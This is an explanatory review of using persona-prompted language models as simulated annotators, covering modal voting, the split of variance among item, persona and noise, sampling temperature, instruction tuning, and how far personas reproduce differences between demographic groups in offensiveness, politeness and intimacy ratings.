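# Simulated annotator populations built from demographic personas: validity, variance and the limits of modal voting

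## What simulated annotators are and what they are meant to estimate

A simulated annotator is a large language model that labels data in place of a person. An annotator gives an item, such as a comment or an image, a label ("offensive") or a rating (4 out of 5). Developers use these labels to train and test machine-learning systems. People differ on questions like offensiveness, so a dataset often holds several people's labels for each item, and collecting them takes time and money. Since about 2022, researchers have tried replacing these people with one model called many times. In each call, they give the model a demographic persona, a short description of a person's social attributes such as sex, age, race, income or politics, and tell it to answer as that person. They then often keep the modal vote, which is the most common label.

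Such a collection of answers resembles a poll. Its usefulness depends on why the answers differ and what the researcher wanted to measure.

### How people label, and why they disagree

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, ran a typical study with human annotators. They took 1,500 Reddit comments and recruited 262 paid participants through Prolific, in proportions matching the US population by sex, age and race. Each person rated 50 comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), and each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yet the averaged ratings correlated at 0.67 with scores that an earlier project had collected for the same comments by a different method. This is the usual reason for asking several people, since a single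 rating is weak evidence and averaging eight or nine gives a much better estimate.

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, trace disagreement between annotators to the text, the task and the annotators themselves. A text can be ambiguous or lack context. Instructions can be vague, and a fine rating scale can produce small differences. Annotators differ in their moral values, experience and identity, and some rush through the work for the pay. In Pei and Jurgens's data, people aged 60 to 64 rated the same comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group, and Black participants rated them 0.18 points higher than Asian participants, while men and women did not differ measurably. Differences like these are why researchers put demographics into prompts. But they are averages, and Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring a person's label from their group.

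People also disagree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts as offensive or not, then label them again two weeks later. Workers repeated their own label 74.4% of the time, while any two workers agreed 68.3% of the time. The sample is tiny, and the researchers chose texts that had split earlier annotators, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary comments. Even so, a good part of the apparent disagreement between two people also appears when one person labels the same text twice.

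Whether disagreement is a problem depends on the purpose of the dataset. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) separates prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one written standard, from descriptive annotation, which asks for personal views and records where they diverge. A platform enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. Average agreement was 73.9% in the group that answered from personal feeling and 93.7% in the group with detailed guidelines. A control group that got the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no guidelines, reached only 72.5%, so the higher agreement came from the detail in the guidelines.

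Taking the majority vote is a reasonable way to resolve disagreement in prescriptive annotation, where a split vote points to a mistake or a gap in the guidelines. But descriptive annotation is meant to record disagreement between annotators, and a majority vote discards it.

### From personas to labels

Building a simulated annotator population starts with choosing attributes. A researcher can copy the profiles of real annotators, as *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) did with five profiles per text. Another option is to combine every value of each attribute with every value of the others. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, 2026), an image study with 1,200 simulated agents, used two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personalities to create 24 personas. Using every combination makes attributes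 easy to compare, but it gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones, so the pooled answer doesn't represent any actual population unless the researcher reweights it.

Each combination then goes into a prompt. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, use a single sentence asking how a person with the listed attributes would rate the text. An invented prompt of that kind:

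> How would a 62-year-old Black woman with a college degree rate the offensiveness of this comment, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive)? Reply with the number only. Comment: "Nobody asked you, genius."

Asking for the rating without describing anyone gives the no-persona control: the same model, task and items, with no persona in the prompt.

Researchers query the model once for each pairing of persona and item. Each query, known as a persona call, counts as one vote, so 24 personas and 1,000 comments require 24,000 calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the standard practice, which treats each call as one draw from the persona's distribution of responses. Some researchers do not sample responses. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, for example, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) read the model's probability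 for each of five answer options, which gives a full distribution from a single call.

Parsing turns the reply into a label. If the model wraps its answer in an explanation or produces a label that is not on the list, the program has to repair the reply or ask again; da Silva and colleagues allowed three retries. In the last step, aggregation, the researcher tallies the votes for each item and keeps the modal vote, the mean or the full tally.

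Each of these steps involves choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four decisions that might affect how closely simulated answers match human ones: the model, its temperature (a setting for how random the output is) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the method for sampling answers on a scale.

### Silicon samples

The method comes from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) built thousands of first-person backstories from the answers of real survey participants and gave them to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Each backstory listed traits such as race, gender, age, ideology and party, and GPT-3 continued the text, for instance by completing a sentence about whom the person had voted for. Argyle and colleagues called the result a silicon sample.

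The method corrects how heavily different backstories are weighted. The internet text that GPT-3 learned from does not represent the population evenly, so the model's unprompted output reflects the wrong mix of backstories. Drawing them from the American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey, corrects the mix. The estimated vote share is then the average, over the people in the survey, of P(V | B), the probability of vote V given backstory B. The estimate depends on the model getting P(V | B) right.

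The silicon sample came fairly close to the survey's results for US presidential elections. Mitt Romney received 39.1% of the simulated vote in 2012, against 40.4% among the survey's participants. Donald Trump received 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. Accuracy for individuals was less even. In 2020, simulated and reported votes matched for 97% of strong partisans but only 53% of independents, hardly better than chance. Argyle and colleagues state that they do not claim to simulate a specific individual.

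Annotation researchers soon took up the technique. Beck and colleagues tried it with 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance (the position a text takes on an issue). Good results in simulating elections don't automatically carry over to annotation, because annotators judge somebody else's text rather than answering questions about themselves. A strong party attachment nearly determines a vote, but the attributes in a typical persona only weakly predict how someone will rate a text. In Pei and Jurgens's analysis of offensiveness, no attribute moved the average rating by more than about 0.4 points from its comparison group. Results are mixed even for surveys. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found simulations were faithful for some outcomes but distorted groups in others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations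 for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) cautions against using demographic personas as a substitute for human input.

### Four targets

Part of the unevenness comes from studies that aim at different things under the same name. Suppose ten women over sixty rate one comment for offensiveness on the five-point scale. Four give it a 1, three give it a 4 and three give it a 5. (The raters are invented.) A simulation of these women could be after any of the following:

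- the single label for the comment, which by modal vote is 1;
- the group's average judgement, which is 3.1;
- the group label distribution, meaning the share of members who give each label: 40% at 1, 30% at 4, 30% at 5;
- the judgement of one particular woman.

Even the single label depends on the rule used to choose it. The modal vote here is "not offensive at all", although six of the ten women chose 4 or 5. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) used posts that each had six human ratings on a five-point toxicity scale, and counted a post as toxic when its average rating was above 2.5. They call this a majority vote. The invented comment would be toxic under their rule. If the annotation is prescriptive, the guidelines determine the correct label, which could be 4 even if most people answered 1.

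Three hypothetical methods each produce ten simulated ratings. The first returns 1 every time, the second returns 3 every time, and the third returns four 1s, three 4s and three 5s, assigned to the ten women at random.

| Simulated ratings | Modal label | Error in the average | Match with the distribution (0 to 1) | Individuals matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | right | 2.1 | 0.475 | 4 of 10 |
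| Always 3 | wrong | 0.1 | 0.575 | 0 of 10 |
| Right mix, handed out at random | right | 0 | 1 | 3.4 of 10 on average |

Occhipinti and colleagues score the match with the distribution by finding the shares of ratings that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They multiply each share by the number of steps it moves, add the results, divide the total by its largest possible value (4 on a five-point scale) and subtract that from 1. Turning ten 3s into the women's ratings means moving 40% by two steps, 30% by one and 30% by two. The total is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.7, so the score is 1 − 1.7/4 = 0.575.

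Always answering 3 gets the average almost exactly right but matches nobody's actual opinion. The random mix exactly reproduces the group's distribution of answers, yet it matches fewer individuals than always answering 1. If we know only a person's group, the group's most common answer is the best guess for that person, but repeating that guess ten times describes a divided group poorly.

Occhipinti and colleagues give a real example of averages hiding a difference. Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment attacking politicians who restrict what women may do with their bodies. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups averaged 2.5. With four raters in each group, the difference in spread could easily be due to chance, but if it were real, judging a method only on averages would miss it.

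Published studies compare simulated annotators with different targets. Fröhling and colleagues ran one experiment against a single label per post and another against patterns in the diversity of human ratings. The case for personas is less obvious in the single-label experiment, because a rater's age or job should not matter if there is one right answer. The hope is that varied raters make different mistakes, which cancel out. Beck and colleagues scored their models against the aggregated label, the spread of labels, and each annotator's own label. Predicting individual annotators' labels proved hard. On five-level toxicity ratings, their two best models matched the annotator's label 44% and 45% of the time with that annotator's profile in the prompt, compared with 43% and 42% without it.

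### Two kinds of error and two scores

Whether varied mistakes cancel depends on what kind of mistakes they are. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement and write an annotator's response as a sum:

response = true value + item difficulty + annotator's tendency + passing noise

Item difficulty covers cases such as a sarcastic remark that nearly everybody finds hard to read. An annotator's tendency is a stable habit such as strictness, and passing noise includes tiredness or a slip of the finger. A further term, used for subjective tasks, covers real differences of interpretation, which are not errors.

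Random error varies from call to call and shrinks when answers are averaged. If the right rating is 3 and each call is independently one point too high or too low with equal chance, a single call is off by 1, but the average of 100 calls is typically off by about 0.1. Shared error affects many calls on the same item in the same way. If the right rating is 4 and every call misses the sarcasm and returns 2, the average is off by 2 whether there are 100 calls or 10,000. In a human crowd, strict and lenient raters partly offset each other. When a single model supplies all the votes, a quirk that would have belonged to one annotator can recur under every persona and become a shared error.

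What counts as error also depends on the target. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they defined error as departure from the consensus label, items varied more than annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the scale of their statistical model). Annotators varied more than items (1.19 and 0.05) when error meant a label that the annotator rejected on review.

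Studies that aim at a single label mostly report two scores. The F1 score for a label combines precision (the share of items given the label that should have it) with recall (the share of items that should have the label that were given it), and it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 10 of 100 comments are offensive, a method that labels every comment inoffensive is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is 0.95 for "inoffensive" and 0 for "offensive", so its macro F1 is 0.47.

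Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two annotators agree on 80% of items and chance alone would produce 50%, their agreement exceeds chance by 30 of a possible 50 percentage points, so kappa is 0.6. The method that calls everything inoffensive gets a kappa of 0, since chance would also give 90% agreement. The correction can be large. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the descriptive group had 73.9% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, of only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%.

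For ordered scales, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the common quadratic version, a miss by one step on a five-point scale is penalized one sixteenth as much as a miss by four. Macro F1 gives no partial credit, so the two scores can differ widely on the same answers. For five levels of sentiment, da Silva and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.309 and a weighted kappa of 0.791. The gap arises because most of the wrong labels were one step from the right ones.

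## Where the variation in persona-conditioned answers comes from

When 24 personas rate the same comments, the ratings can vary for reasons other than the personas' viewpoints. Some comments are worse than others, rewording the prompt can change a rating, and a model that picks its words partly at random may give different answers to the same prompt. To find out how much each cause contributes, a researcher can write a simulated answer as a sum of these effects, much as Chew and colleagues do for human annotators.

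### Splitting the variance

answer = overall mean + item + persona + persona-by-item interaction + wording + noise

The item term is how far a comment's average rating lies from the overall mean, and the persona term is the same for a persona. The interaction is whatever a persona does on one particular comment beyond those two averages. Wording covers changes in how the researcher phrases the prompt, and noise covers differences between identical calls. If the terms are independent of one another, their variances add up:

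Var(answer) = σ²(item) + σ²(persona) + σ²(persona × item) + σ²(wording) + σ²(noise)

In this invented example, two personas each rate three comments twice, from 1 to 5:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2.0 |
| Persona B | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 3.0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The average ratings of the three comments are 1 below, equal to and 1 above the overall mean of 2.5, so the item variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Persona A's average is 0.5 below the overall mean and persona B's is 0.5 above it, so the persona variance is 0.25. For persona A on comment 3, these averages predict 2.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 3, but the actual average is 2, so the interaction is −1. On each of the other two comments it is +0.5. Persona B's interactions have the opposite signs, so the interaction variance is (0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/3 = 0.5.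 Repeated calls differ by one point in four of the six cells, which adds 0.17 of noise variance.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.67 | 42.1% |
| Persona | 0.25 | 15.8% |
| Persona × item | 0.50 | 31.6% |
| Noise | 0.17 | 10.5% |

With only two calls per cell, some noise leaks into the other terms. Researchers normally fit a statistical model that corrects for this.

The table doesn't include wording because the example uses a single prompt, so any effect of its phrasing can't be separated from the ratings. If a second phrasing raised every average by half a point, the wording variance would be 0.06. Phrasing can also change the order in which the rated texts rank. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on splitting the variance of model ratings, distinguishes this effect from that of prompts that make every rating harsher or milder.

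Only the two persona terms can represent diversity of viewpoint. Item variance is common to all personas, and variance from wording and noise would remain without a persona in the prompt. The interaction usually matters more for labelling, because the persona term shifts a persona's scores by the same amount on every comment. It therefore doesn't change how the comments rank or show which ones divide people. In the example, it predicts a one-point gap between A and B on every comment, but they agree on comments 1 and 2 and are three points apart on comment 3.

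Among people, the interaction between person and question is large. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a survey in which about 2,000 participants answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. After subtracting each question's average answer, they attributed 6.4% of the remaining variation to a person's general tendency to answer high or low, 54.8% to stable reactions to particular questions, and 38.8% to noise. General tendencies can account for a larger share in annotation. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Overall differences between annotators made up 29.1% of the variance from random factors, and the annotator-by-item interaction made up 22.9%. With only three raters, though, one unusually strict or lenient rater can account for much of the 29.1%.

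Studies of simulated respondents don't always separate the interaction between persona and scenario from noise. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gave models personas and had them choose how to act in described scenarios. Persona accounted for 3.75% of the variance in their choices, the scenario for about 39% and the residual for 57%. The residual includes any effect of persona that differs between scenarios, so 3.75% is a lower bound on what the personas contributed.

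*Answering the persona, not the person* measured noise directly by having GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 15 attitude questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. The personas were based on real participants in the European Social Survey and listed country, nine social and demographic attributes and 21 personal values. On average, 82.5% of the variance in answers to a question was between personas and 17.5% was between repeated calls. Because the variance was split separately for each question, the 82.5% combines the persona term and the persona-by-question interaction.

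Personas can account for a large share of the variance in a model's answers without making the simulation accurate. In the study's full sample of 14,000 personas, the listed attributes predicted 2.4 times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers as in the answers of the people they described, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Answers also varied far less between repeated calls than between real people with the same profile, with call-to-call variance equal to only 12% of the human variance that the attributes left unexplained.

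### Randomness in the calls

Most of the noise comes from sampling. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then draws one. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T before the draw and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the ratings 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they are 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero the model always takes the most probable token.

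Raising the temperature makes simulated annotators disagree more, but not necessarily in the way human annotators do. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 2 label tweets about Brexit for hate speech as six different personas. Agreement among the personas, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 at temperature zero and 0.58 at temperature 0.8. Among the six human annotators, it was only 0.35. A still higher temperature might well bring the model down to 0.35, but the extra disagreement would come from random draws, so it wouldn't help predict who objects to which tweet.

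Setting the temperature to zero can also hide differences between personas. Suppose one persona gives "not offensive" a probability of 55% and another gives it 95%. At a temperature of zero, both always answer "not offensive". At a temperature of 1, repeated calls would reveal the difference. A single call per persona can't separate such a difference from chance, so repeated calls are useful even to a researcher who only cares about the personas. Researchers can instead read the probabilities directly if the provider exposes them. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 series of reasoning models, don't let users set the temperature.

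Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in a 16-bit number format that many models use. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then 1 gives about 1.008, but starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small to change the rounded total. A provider's server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the server carries out these sums (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). A prompt may get one answer when run alone and another in a batch (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026).

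These rounding differences are tiny, so they matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" was more likely than "have" on one hardware setup (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was slightly more likely on another (46.65% to 46.64%). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible effects on probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant effects on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A one-token label should therefore be stable for a clear-cut comment but may flip for a borderline one.

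Models that write out long reasoning before answering are more sensitive to rounding, since one changed word early on can redirect everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, compared with less than 2 points for two ordinary instruction-tuned models. More precise 32-bit arithmetic removed almost all of the variation. None of this work used personas, but rounding happens whatever the prompt contains, so the variation it causes counts as noise in persona-conditioned answers too.

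### The persona text and its format

A persona changes the text that the model reads, and how much this changes the answer depends heavily on the model, as Beck and colleagues showed with models released up to 2023. They compared the majority vote across several profiles with the same model's label without a profile. In the most extreme case, Dolly, a small model, changed more than 80% of its labels on one dataset. Hate-speech labels changed much less. No text's label changed under all 17 models, so the texts alone can't explain the changes. Models that changed more labels did not become more accurate.

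Beck and colleagues also reworded the instruction without changing the profile. One paraphrase changed 35% of the sentiment labels from OPT-IML, a Meta model, when the prompt contained a profile, and 24% when it did not. For toxicity labels from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, the figures were 10% with a profile and 19% without. Much of the apparent sensitivity to personas is therefore sensitivity to prompts in general. A researcher who changes the persona and the phrasing together cannot separate their effects.

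Persona prompts can take several forms. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found three common ways of assigning a role. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a person, or present the attributes as answers in an interview. It can also signal the attributes through a name such as "Ms. Garcia", a plain description, or a labelled list of categories. Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations on five open models.

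Format had the clearest effect on free text. When models wrote self-descriptions, interviews and names led to fewer stereotyped words and more varied content than direct descriptions did. Some models responded to English prompts in another language when the persona was described as Hispanic, and using names largely prevented this. But names also convey information the researcher didn't intend. Models sometimes assumed that a persona with a surname common among Black Americans lived in France.

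The format mattered less for multiple-choice survey questions, which are closer to annotation. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real group's. For the best model, this distance averaged between 0.12 and 0.14 depending on the format, compared with 0.25 for random answers. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) also reports that reordering or rephrasing the persona description barely affected the results. This is compatible with the label changes Beck and colleagues counted, because a model can switch many labels and still get the same score.

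A persona's content matters as well as its wording. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that the models relied on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. When asked about personal responsibility for climate change, GPT-5-mini relied mostly on how much the persona cared about nature. That attribute accounted for 62% of the variation that the persona could predict in the model's answers, compared with 25% in people's answers, for which country was the best predictor. When the researchers withheld the leading attribute, the next one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. A demographic persona for rating comments contains no such statement of values, so the model has to infer an attitude from age, sex or income. Adding political affiliation could therefore change the answers more than adding several other attributes would.

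### How instruction tuning narrows the answers

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict how text continues. If similar texts continue one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, the model predicts best by assigning those probabilities to the two continuations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of the instruction tuning that follows, the developer instead rewards the model for answers that people prefer. If people prefer one answer even slightly, the model gets the most reward by giving that answer every time, and the reward does little to preserve the 60/40 split.

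Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. It was good at finding a group's majority opinion, but its answer distributions were further from the real ones than random answers were. At a temperature of 1, an option with a probability of 99.9% will not be chosen in about one draw in a thousand. If a single alternative held the remaining 0.1%, the temperature would have to be about 3.1 to make the split 90/10, and Sarumi and colleagues used temperatures no higher than 0.8.

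Such confidence also affects how much a persona can change the answer. Suppose a persona divides the odds of the leading option by 2.7. An option that started at 60% falls to 36% and loses its lead, while one that started at 99.9% falls only to 99.7%. When the model is that confident, a weak cue has no visible effect, but a strong one can flip the answer almost completely.

*Answering the persona, not the person* found that personas' answers can vary less or more than real people's, depending on the question. When asked how interested they were in politics, 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's personas answered "quite interested", compared with 33.2% of the real participants. When asked whether children should learn obedience, the personas varied more than people did, largely according to how much they valued following rules. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce variance on every question.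 The study cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's output less varied, but notes that this doesn't prove it caused the narrowing in the two models tested. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is a more direct test of the effect of tuning.

### How much demographics explain

Even a model that used demographics perfectly could reproduce only the disagreement that demographics account for. Hu and Collier estimated how much that is in ten annotation datasets covering tasks such as toxicity, politeness and irony. They predicted each human rating from the annotator's attributes, while allowing every text its own average. The attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance, with a median of about 3%, and the dataset with the highest figure also recorded attitudes and behaviour. In Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings,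 attributes explained 2.9% of the variance and the texts explained 29%, leaving about two thirds unexplained by either. By comparison, attributes explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

Hu and Collier then gave the attributes to language models and asked for individual annotators' ratings in four of the datasets. With a persona added, the share of variance that the predictions explained changed by +6, −1, +1 and −2 percentage points in the four datasets, averaged across six models. The +6 came mostly from one base model, Llama-2-70b, which went from 17% to 40% on toxicity. The attributes explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample, so most of the jump must have some other cause. The longer prompt may have helped the model understand the task. GPT-4, which did much better than Llama-2-70b without a persona, got slightly worse with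 one.

Personas helped most on texts where annotators disagreed often but by small amounts. On these texts, a one-point adjustment can be enough to match a particular annotator. On political survey questions, one of the best models captured 81% of the variance that a regression on the persona attributes could explain. But when the attributes explained less than 10% of the variance, as they do in most annotation datasets, the model often captured almost none of that explainable part.

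Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, report a similar figure for sexism. They analysed labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, with six annotators per tweet, and state in the abstract that demographic factors account for 8% of the variance. This figure is doubtful because it is what remains after the 92.3% they attribute to other sources in their model, and in the results section they attribute that remainder to demographics and residual error together.

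The published variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language. A logistic mixed model like this one has a fixed residual variance of 3.29, which brings the total to 42.85. The residual is 7.7% of that total, the same as the share left after the 92.3%. The "8%" therefore appears to be residual error, with no demographic share. Tweets account for 79% of the variance and individual annotators for 13%.

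In the study's estimates for specific groups, age and gender made no significant difference. The odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators, with region and the other attributes held equal. For annotators in Africa, the odds were only 0.06 times those for annotators in Europe. A Black annotator living in Africa would therefore be less likely to label a tweet sexist than a white annotator living in Europe, although race alone would predict the opposite. A persona that specifies only race omits the effect of region.

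These odds also mean that an attribute can matter a great deal on some items and hardly at all on others. If a white annotator has a 50% chance of calling a borderline tweet sexist, multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises the chance to 85%. For a tweet with a 0.3% chance, typical of clearly harmless tweets in this dataset, the same multiplication gives 1.6%. Because tweets vary so widely, most are far from the borderline, and the group difference rarely changes a label.

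Averages can also hide an interaction between group and comment. Suppose one of two equally large groups rates 5 of 100 comments two points higher than the other, the groups agree on the rest, and the total variance is 1.5. Group differences then account for 3.3% of the variance, nearly all of it from the interaction. The 0.1-point difference between the groups' overall averages explains less than 0.2%. Hu and Collier's regressions include no interaction between attributes and texts, so they would capture only that smaller share. Their results limit what a persona can add through general strictness or leniency, but demographics could matter more on particular comments.

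Survey data from Ahn and colleagues suggest that whether models can find those comments depends on the topic. They compared GPT-4.1-mini's predictions with people's stable reactions to particular questions, using personas that contained much more than demographics. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance around the questions' average answers. On 29 questions on other subjects, it recovered 0.4 points, although people's stable reactions made up about half of the variance in both sets. In a related dataset, where the researchers could vary the persona, demographics alone explained 2.2% of this variance, and the full record of a person's earlier answers explained 4.4%. A demographic persona is probably most useful for comments whose subject is closely tied to the attributes it lists.

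## Whether personas reproduce differences between demographic groups

A persona reproduces a group difference if it moves the model's answers in the direction that the named group departs from everyone else, and by the same amount. In the offensiveness data that Pei and Jurgens collected, for example, Black annotators rated comments about 0.2 points above the overall average, so a faithful Black persona would raise the model's ratings by about 0.2 points. Even then the ratings could be far from the group's, because the model may have started too high or too low. It helps to keep these two problems apart:

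group's average = overall human average + d

persona's average = overall human average + b + r

error = b + (r − d)

Here d is the group's real departure from the average, r is the departure the model produces for that group, and b is an offset common to all the personas, which combines the model's error without a persona and any change that every persona causes. Suppose d is 0.2. A model with b = 0.5 and r = 0.2 reproduces the group difference exactly but misses the group's average by 0.5 points. A model with b = 0 and r = −0.1 gets the direction of the difference wrong but misses the average by only 0.3 points. A study that measures total error and a study that compares personas with each other can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

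### Offensiveness, politeness and intimacy

Occhipinti and colleagues ran the most detailed test on annotation. They compared 23 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) with 971 people who had rated 7,210 English texts on five-point scales. The texts were Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, work emails rated for politeness, and tweets rated for intimacy. Eleven models were base models and twelve were instruction-tuned, and they ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model rated each text without a persona and again with profiles that named one or two of gender, age, race and education.

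Their score for how closely two distributions match, s, is based on the earth mover's distance: the shares that have to move, times the number of steps. For distributions p and q over K ordered options:

EMD(p, q) = Σ |(p₁ + … + pₖ) − (q₁ + … + qₖ)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

Each term compares the shares at or below option k. If 12% of one distribution and none of the other lies at option 1, then 12% has to cross the line between options 1 and 2. The score is s = 1 − EMD(p, q)/(K − 1), and the effect of a persona is the change in fit:

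Δs = s(with persona, group) − s(without persona, group)

A positive Δs means that the persona brought the model closer to the group it names.

Four men and four women rated the Reddit comment about politicians and women's bodies. The table also shows ratings of the comment from Llama 70B, a Meta model.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.50 |
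| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 2.50 |
| Model, no persona | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 3.47 |
| Model, man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 2.45 |
| Model, woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1.20 |

For the male persona, the four terms of the distance (0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01) add up to 0.35, so the fit with men is s = 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.91, compared with 0.76 without a persona. The female persona raised the fit with women from 0.64 to 0.67. However, the personas also created a gap of 1.25 points between simulated men and women, although the real averages were the same. The fit improved because the model's original ratings were too high for everyone and both personas lowered them.

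Across all the texts, personas improved the fit of 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they improved the fit of five, worsened it for five and left two unchanged, and the average change was close to zero. Without personas, however, the base models' fit was 0.077 worse than that of their instruction-tuned versions, so the gain made up only a fraction of the difference. Larger instruction-tuned models fitted annotators better overall, but size had almost no relation to how much a persona helped.

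Although the average change is near zero, fit fell for some groups. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator reduced its fit with Black annotators by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. A loss of 0.074 equals moving 30% of the probability one step further from the group's ratings. Fit with women and with Asian annotators also fell on offensiveness, and the largest loss in the study, 0.087, was for Black women. White personas improved fit slightly. On politeness, no minority persona reduced fit, and base models improved on average for every group.

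Few Black annotators rated any one text, so the distributions of their ratings are rough estimates. This matters less for Δs, because the ratings with and without the persona are compared with the same estimate. Occhipinti and colleagues also checked the group comparisons using equal numbers of annotators and using a score that counts only whether the most likely rating is right.

The instruction-tuned models probably rated comments as too offensive even without a persona, which would explain why the Black persona worsened their fit to Black annotators' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, where one rating step is 0.25, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the overall average. The Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080, which is in the right direction but about 50% too far. The same shift would have improved a model that started at the human average, moving it from 0.052 below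 the group to 0.028 above it. The results across all models and personas support this explanation, because the more a persona raised offensiveness ratings, the more fit the model lost (correlation −0.93).

On politeness, the relation was reversed. Without a persona, the models' ratings averaged 0.38, well below the human mean of 0.58, so a persona that raised the ratings tended to bring them closer to those of whichever group it named. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. Asian annotators, for example, rated emails slightly less polite than average, but the Asian persona made the models rate them more polite.

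Subtracting one persona's shift from another's cancels the offset they share and leaves the difference between groups. The table shows these differences, calculated from the published shifts, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Difference in average rating | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black − White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, Asian − White | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
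| Offensiveness, women − men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black − White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian − White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Politeness, women − men | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy, Black − White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy, Asian − White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
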